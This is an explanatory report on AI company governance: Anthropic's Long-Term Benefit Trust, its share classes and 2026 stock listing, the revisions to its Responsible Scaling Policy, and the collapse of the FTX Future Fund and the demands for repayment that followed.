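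These objections apply mainly to unwritten and permanent terms. A charity offered money with a clear written condition can refuse it, or can insist on an end date or a way to change the condition with the attorney general's consent. A ten-year condition agreed in 2016 would have covered both the 2019 subsidiary and the 2025 conversion, and expired by the end of 2026.

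## Anthropic's first investors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Musk gave money to OpenAI without a written agreement, but Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a committee of outsiders that would later elect some of the company's directors. That committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

### Why the founders chose a company

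Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. The founders left partly because they thought OpenAI did not focus enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. They set up Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whereas OpenAI had started as a charity.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the Trust, explain this choice in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They write that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a similar reason: "our ability to do effective safety research depends on building frontier models", meaning the most advanced AI systems. Commercial success would help pay for these systems. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top" among AI companies, and thought it had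 to be a viable competitor to do so.

This explains why the founders wanted investors, but not why they didn't put a nonprofit in charge of the company, as OpenAI had. Neither account mentions OpenAI, but Dario Amodei was working there in 2019 when it created a for-profit subsidiary, so he had seen a charity struggle to raise enough capital. By starting as a company, Anthropic avoided the later dispute over what investors owed a charity for its assets. But it also meant that no attorney general would supervise Anthropic as a charity, so the founders had to find another way to hold the company to its mission.

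In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic committed to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording fits concerns about human extinction better, but neither version mentions safety, and a board could defend most decisions under either.

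### Tallinn's investment and his doubts

Anthropic (2021) announced on May 28 that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round, the Series A. OpenAI's donors had taken five years to give a similar amount, $133 million. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the next round.

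Tallinn had once offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and had met Amodei there regularly, but he gave OpenAI nothing. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had had mixed feelings about the new company, because it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" but it was also "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone move faster. He still considered Anthropic more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, and noted that it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

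Tallinn has since defended the investment by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had not. He also says that he spends his returns on AI safety. If he is right about the venture capitalists, his money did little to speed up AI, but it also gave him little bargaining power, because the founders could have raised money elsewhere. He could still offer them an investor who cared about more than profit, which he believes they wanted at that stage.

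Tallinn's one request was that Anthropic give a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, the former executive director of MIRI, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn did not take a seat himself, but wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

It is unclear whether Tallinn or the other investors also asked for the committee of outsiders. Anthropic says it had been developing the idea since the company began, which suggests the founders offered it. The investors at least accepted a plan that would eventually take control of the board from shareholders, including themselves.

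### How the Trust works

The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic used the time to revise the design with lawyers from Yale, Harvard and the firm Wilson Sonsini, who also looked for weaknesses in it. Anthropic published the result in September 2023.

Anthropic reasoned that even a PBC's directors have good cause to put shareholders first, because they answer to nobody else. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with power over the board and no interest in the profits. The arrangement works as follows:

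1. When it closed its third major funding round in 2023, Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. These shares elect and remove certain directors.
2. The Trust's power grew in stages. It could at first elect one of the five directors, then two, then three.
3. Five trustees decide how to use the shares. They serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.
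4. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.
5. Anthropic must warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to the LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

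The timetable for the second step depended partly on fundraising. A passage from the certificate, quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set the final stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, two and a half years early. New investment thus strengthened the Trust, though it usually weakens those guarding an organization's mission, as it did at OpenAI.

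The right to information addresses a problem that OpenAI's directors complained about in 2023. On important decisions, Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to advance notice, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block them. To stop a decision, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The 2024 certificate set a notice period of five calendar days for a sale of shares carrying half the votes.

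Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so they may not pursue safety without regard to profit. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have had to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions since October 2025.

### Who the trustees have been

The first five trustees all had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Moskovitz and Tuna are the movement's largest funders.

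| First trustee | Position in 2023 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organization RAND | Founding director of the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, which Open Philanthropy funded |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | GiveWell recommended its work to donors |
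| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed effective altruist projects | Formerly on Open Philanthropy's staff |

None of these connections gave a donor legal power over a trustee. However, several trustees ran organizations that received money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had invested in Anthropic, although these trustees had no financial stake in the company themselves.

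Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust replaced neither of them in 2024. It therefore had three trustees when it gained the power to choose a majority of the board that November. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025. Anthropic said he would help it deal with AI's effects on national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined later, and Bahl and Robinson left. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined on July 9, 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies.

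That left four trustees (Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs) and one vacancy. Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. The new trustees are better known to the public, and their careers have depended much less on effective altruism and its funders. But none of the four made a career in AI safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise.

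The change is smaller than it looks, because the first group included only one researcher who worked mainly on AI safety, Christiano. Two of the others came from global health. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main task is to choose directors, which arguably requires judgment of people more than technical knowledge. Bernanke's experience of financial crises may also be useful to a company that expects AI to disrupt the economy. But to decide whether the directors were ignoring a technical danger, the trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers.

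Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee, and his legal and diplomatic experience suits the job. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce this risk.

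### What the Trust has done

The Trust was late to start electing directors. Under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it was supposed to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, until May 2024. The Trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority of the five-member board, that November. When Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025, he was only the second director the Trust had elected.

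Chris Liddell, who had served in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, followed. The board has since grown to seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him. Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

The delays did not break any published rule, since the Trust may elect directors but does not have to do so by a set date. A careful search takes time, and few people are both qualified to oversee an AI company and free of conflicts of interest. But the founders' own seats were filled, so each vacancy left them with a larger share of the board's votes.

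Of the directors the Trust elected, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The Trust also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its mission. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

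The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to change a decision. It may have had no occasion to, since Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the Trust to leave everyday business alone and concern itself with extreme events, such as a choice between careful testing and being first to market. The trustees, who also advise the company's leaders, may have changed plans privately. Or they may have been reluctant to challenge managers who knew far more than they did. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the trustees advised and whether Anthropic followed it.

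### A board with one empty seat

Loops describes the board as it stood in October 2026:

| Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred shares (issued to investors) | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The Trust's directors could outvote the others four to three if all seven seats were filled. With six directors, each group has three votes, and the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

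Suppose managers ask the board to approve the release of a powerful model. The three directors elected by the Trust want more tests, while the Amodeis and Razavi vote to release it. A three-to-three tie would normally defeat the proposal, but Dario Amodei has the deciding vote and can approve the release. If the Trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who also wanted more tests, the proposal would have failed by four votes to three.

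If the Trust's directors instead propose a delay, a three-to-three vote defeats the proposal, whether or not Amodei uses his deciding vote. So while the seat is empty, those directors need support from someone the Trust did not elect, both to stop a release and to order a delay. But in a vote on dismissing Amodei, he would have a conflict of interest and so could not break a tie. If he also had to recuse himself, the Trust's three directors could outvote the remaining two.

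The example assumes that each group votes together, but real directors often don't, and those elected by the Trust don't have to follow its wishes. The example also assumes that the question reaches the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board decide whether to release dangerous models. The Trust could remove the first problem by filling the seat, and Anthropic could settle the second by stating which releases need the board's approval.

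### Whether shareholders can undo the Trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. But it did not say how large those supermajorities had to be, and it did not publish the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* therefore argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

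Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, then obtained the certificates of incorporation from the state of Delaware. As *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports, they contain two ways of reaching the shareholder vote needed to change the Trust's rights:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | More than half of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
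| One combined vote | 75% of all votes, leaving out the Trust's | 85% of all votes, leaving out the Trust's |

Either way, at least 75 percent of the board also had to agree. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so two directors elected by the Trust could have blocked a change.

The separate votes gave the early investors something Musk never had, a vote as a group that later funding rounds could not dilute even as they reduced the investors' share of the company. Since November 2025, holders of more than half of the Series A shares have been able to block the first route. They cannot necessarily block the second, in which their shares count with everyone else's.

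These rules may protect the Trust better than critics first feared. Loops studied the certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026 and found no provision that lets other shareholders override the Trust. The Class T stock can become ordinary stock only if the Trust agrees and several groups of shareholders approve by large majorities. But Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, confirm that a supermajority of shareholders can amend it without the trustees. Loops infers that this power is in the trust agreement. If so, shareholders might change the rules for the trustees, such as how long they serve or who appoints them, without changing the Class T stock.

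Anthropic's defence is that the Trust is an experiment and that few people get such a design right on the first attempt. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but wanted a remedy in case they used their powers badly. It also raised the required majorities over time because it expected that corrections would become less necessary and the stakes higher. This is a reasonable way to design an untested institution, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise do lasting damage to a company and no one could remove them. The argument justifies a way to override the Trust, but it doesn't justify keeping the terms secret. Anthropic could have kept all these safeguards and still published the agreement with any confidential details removed.

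Critics also worried about who can enforce the Trust's terms in court. The trust agreement gives this power to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Stein-Perlman at first saw this as a possible loophole, but an independent person told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. But the Trust is supposed to restrain the company and its shareholders, so they have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with Anthropic. They would be more likely to sue if the trustees gave profit too little weight. The published descriptions include no right for outsiders, such as an attorney general or a safety organization, to enforce the Trust's purpose.

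The agreement was still unpublished on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz. Four days later Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares to the public, which included a special share giving the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

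## Anthropic's stock market listing and its safety policy

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the offering at $81.3 billion, the largest ever. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. The company's new owners included a great many people and funds with no particular interest in AI safety, but Anthropic had designed its shares to give these investors very little say.

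Anthropic filed its first public prospectus on October 26 and amended it three times before pricing the shares at $83 on November 18, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. The amendments added recent financial results, the price and the number of shares, but did not change the main governance terms. The final prospectus, cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), gives the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, as in October.

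### Five classes of shares

In October Anthropic told investors that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
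| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The "general vote" covers whatever Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors that the Trust does not choose. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of such votes. But they can more easily sue over the directors' balancing duty. Because Anthropic is now a listed public benefit corporation (PBC), $2 million worth of shares is enough to bring a case. Before the listing, it would have taken about $19 billion worth at the last private valuation of $965 billion. A donor worried about safety could now afford to sue, though the case would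 be hard to win.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares, which have no votes. In most companies, two investors with a combined 28 percent could use their votes to put heavy pressure on the board. The seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, that bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering also got no votes with them. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares, but the 49.9 percent limit still applies.

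Some of these partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to press for a change of policy. But Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Regardless of who has the votes, it needs fast growth to pay these bills.

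### How the founders keep control

The founders own a small part of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei has about 2 percent, one of the smallest stakes of any founder taking a company public in decades. Founders who want to keep control usually hold shares with ten or more votes each, so they lose votes whenever they sell or donate those shares. Anthropic instead put its founders' extra votes into a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote regardless of how many other shares exist or who owns them.

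Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Together the seven own nearly 13 percent of the shares outstanding. If they all keep their pledges, they will own about 2.5 percent but still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away as much as 98 percent and keep a say over the Class F share.

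The arrangement removes one reason for a founder to put off giving. It also means the people in control will eventually have much less to gain from a higher share price, which should make it easier for them to accept a loss for the sake of safety. But the recipients may not become independent shareholders. Rijo reports that Amodei already votes the shares of two charities.

The seven founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, and a majority of those still in it decide how to vote. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as the other votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes supported a proposal, 60 percent of the Class F votes would also go in favor, and the proposal would pass.

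The founders' 50.1 percent share of the vote lapses once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, the share stays the same as founders leave. Directing the vote takes four people when all seven founders remain but would take only two if three were left, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei. Reducing the percentage with each departure would have avoided this concentration, but it would also have ended the founders' majority as soon as one left.

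KSL reports that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Only one group comes up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not quickly replace even the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would become the most powerful single voter.

### Electing a director, selling the company, changing the Trust

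Together, the Trust and the founders can elect the whole board. The Trust fills four of the seven seats without shareholder approval, and the founders hold a majority of the votes in the general election for the other three. Zinner mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats. If that approval must come from outside the Trust, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, and their majority depends on someone else's agreement.

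The founders also have a small part in choosing the trustees. The trustees still appoint their own successors and only have to notify the board's nominating committee first, but the committee's members can comment on a proposed trustee. One of those members is Daniela Amodei, a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to include her.

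Under Delaware's ordinary merger rules, the board and then the shareholders would have to approve a sale of the whole company. Four directors elected by the Trust could block a sale if they voted together, and the founders could block it with their 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. A buyer who acquired every Class A share without the board's agreement would still have a minority of the general vote and no power over the Trust's seats. The trustees do not vote on a sale themselves, although the certificate in force before the listing entitled them to advance notice.

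The board would also be freer than most to refuse a takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter to explain why. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by turning him down, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. A PBC's directors may weigh that concern against the price, which is consistent with the Delaware court's July 2026 ruling.

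The decision to change or end the Trust is the most important of the three, because the Trust's other powers depend on it. Before the listing, shareholders could amend the Trust without the trustees through a supermajority vote, known as the "failsafe". In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could even terminate the Trust.

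The new share classes appear to have moved this power. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust, but only with the employees' consent. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections. Outside investors can hardly assemble a large majority because the founders hold more than half of the general vote.

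Investors in Anthropic's first funding round, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, seem to have lost their group veto over one route to changing the Trust's rights when the company listed. They had held the veto for about five years through a separate vote, but none of the five new share classes is reserved for them. The veto was one of the few legal protections that early safety-minded investors had obtained from any AI company.

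The employees' consent could be a real check. Many joined Anthropic for its mission, and they know more about its models than any trustee does. But they work for the founders, and Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so most have been there less than two years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff sided with him. Anthropic's staff may well side with Amodei if the trustees ever clash with him.

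### The Public Benefit Fund

Eight days before filing the prospectus, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. It might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations.

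The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, and the shares carry no votes. Anthropic says it chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. The choice also avoided the legal limits on a charity's assets. Anthropic controls the money until the fund pays it out, and has not announced an outside body that can make the fund spend it. The Trust has some indirect influence through the board, because it elects most of the directors.

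The OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity that appoints OpenAI's directors, is a much stronger institution than Anthropic's fund. But OpenAI had to compensate its nonprofit for what the nonprofit gave up, whereas Anthropic's fund is voluntary.

Anthropic estimates that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, including the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations. About half of employees take part in the programme, according to the announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). By a rough calculation, the founders' pledges come to 8 percent of the shares and the fund to 5 percent, leaving about 7 percent from employees' donations and the company's matching gifts. Most of the 20 percent would therefore come from pledges and matched donations, and the donors will presumably choose where much of it goes. Some are likely to give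 to AI safety, so Anthropic's staff could become larger funders of the field than the people who first funded Anthropic.

### The promise to pause

The share classes determine who can overrule whom, but they do not require Anthropic to take any particular precaution. Its main promise about precautions was the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a higher level, Anthropic had to put that level's protections in place.

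Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them before it could comply with the safety procedures. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Competition from other companies was not a sufficient reason to continue.

The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust. The trustees could therefore advise the board but had no veto, and in September 2023 they had not yet elected any directors. The public had no obvious way to enforce the promise either, since Anthropic had made it in its own policy, not in a contract or its certificate of incorporation.

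Anthropic revised the policy several times over the next two years:

- In October 2024 it replaced the policy with a more flexible version. The new text added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, which made it stricter in one respect. But it also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. (Google's framework contains a similar allowance.) The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and would share their decision with the board and the Trust.
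- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could significantly help a government's weapons programme.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer covered some sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. About a week later it applied the third level's protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thus lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it, though it also put strong new protections in place before it knew for certain that the model needed them.

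In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The third version of its safety policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

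### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone. The company had also learned that its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could achieve the strongest forms of security without government help. When it wrote the first policy, it hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Many companies published frameworks, but governments did not require anyone to pause.

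These are serious arguments, but Anthropic could have made most of them in 2023. It already had competitors then, and a promise to pause puts a company at a disadvantage only when others keep going. An investor or employee who trusted the promise had reason to think Anthropic had considered this. The public may learn more about the dangers from the new reports than from the old policy, but the reports do not oblige Anthropic to stop. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment at which people would raise the alarm.

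The Trust was in a weak position to object. It had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had elected no more than three, and the board had three others at the time. The Trust's appointees therefore could not have outvoted the others, although nothing suggests that they wanted to. They gained a temporary majority only when Vas Narasimhan joined in April. The trustees have not published the advice they gave.

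The trustees may have gained a somewhat larger role since then. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the June 2026 draft prospectus, lists the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review would give trustees without technical training a second opinion on the staff's judgment. An unfavourable review would not stop a model by itself, but it could give the Trust's directors a reason to act.

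Anthropic did keep two other promises when it was expensive to do so. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to remove contract terms that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic refused. The department raised the possibility of using emergency powers to force the company to comply and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation as illegal retaliation.

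*the trust*, an unsigned essay on Anthropic's governance, contrasts these two absolute limits with the promise to pause, which depended on judgments about what a model could do and whether the safeguards were ready. Breaking an absolute rule is easier to notice and harder to explain away. The essay also observes that the pause promise failed before the Trust's powers had matured. Keeping the limits and keeping the promise carried different risks. The contract was worth a little over $200 million, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The designation threatened far more than the contract, but a long pause in training could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

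By autumn 2026, Amodei was calling for AI companies to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. He adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so it may understate what the founders would do in an emergency. But the new shareholders relied on it when they decided to invest, and they have little reason to expect a pause.

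### A shield for the mission, or for the founders

In its filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, the Class F share protects a long-term project from shareholders who want higher profits next quarter. The argument has some merit, since the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth and refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to the business. Their majority also makes it very hard for outside investors to use the failsafe against the Trust, a provision that critics had considered the weakest point of the design since 2023.

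The Trust already protected the board from impatient shareholders, since it could elect most of the directors without them. The Class F share mainly added protection for the founders. It lets them choose three directors and, on Mowshowitz's reading, change the Trust with the employees' help. The trustees are supposed to make sure that the founders balance profit against the mission, but they might hesitate if the founders could respond by rewriting the trustees' powers.

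The Trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive if they had a majority and stayed united, and the founders could not vote those directors out. But in early October one of the Trust's four seats was still empty, and a board that dismissed Amodei would need to keep the staff's support for longer than OpenAI's board did. As Popular AI notes, the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to rely on the directors to raise a problem in time.

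The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports the critics on one point, because Anthropic weakened its most important safety promise nine months before it had public shareholders, citing competition from other laboratories. Stronger founder control does not address that pressure, since the founders concluded that Anthropic had to keep up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. If the founders and the Trust disagree about whether to accept that cost, the founders are better placed to win as long as at least three of them stay.

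## FTX's collapse and the funding of independent evaluators

The FTX Future Fund gave away money faster than any earlier funder of AI safety organizations, and it closed within nine months of launching. Some nonprofits never received grants they were counting on, and others faced demands to return money they had already spent. Nonprofits that study and test AI systems have since looked for a wider range of donors. METR, one of the main testers, also refuses donations from AI companies and from their employees, who are becoming some of the richest potential donors in the field.

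### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the fund in February 2022. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund would distribute at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

The fund chose its grants in three ways. The figures below are rounded, so the totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows:

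| Who chose | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors and other outside recommenders | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to regrantors, who were part-time grantmakers from outside the fund. According to its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), most of the first 21 had between $250,000 and a few million dollars. The fund thought people with local knowledge would find good projects that a large funder would miss. By April it had more than 100 regrantors. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and typically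 decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, plus a bonus if it later supported a project they had found.

Outsiders chose more than half of the fund's spending on AI, and a researcher turned down by one regrantor could try another. The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, which protected them from lobbying and flattery but made it harder to notice if they favoured their friends.

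The FTX Future Fund had let many people make grant decisions, but all their budgets depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. On November 10, 2022, as FTX was failing, the fund's staff resigned. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund seemed unable to pay many grants it had committed to. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues also posted their resignation on the EA Forum, which many of the grantees read. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Anyone still waiting for a grant would have had to compete with FTX's customers for whatever money was left.

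### The demands for repayment

American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some of the money the company gave away in the two years before it filed. The estate can do this if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of reasonably equal value in return. A charity usually gives its donors nothing in return, so it can lose a donation even if it acted honestly. In 1998, Congress protected many gifts to charities, but only those made by individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors.

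Some people at the affected charities think Congress should extend this protection to gifts by companies. They point out that a charity may have spent the money as the donor asked, long before anyone suspected fraud. One argument against this is that the money did some good for the charity's cause but none for the people it was taken from. A second is that a broad exemption could encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite causes before creditors could reach it. The second argument seems stronger in FTX's case, since the fund gave away so much in its last few months.

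FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner's report, quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly, who worked with Open Philanthropy's legal team, also knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demands. The demands turned out differently for four AI safety and effective altruist organizations.

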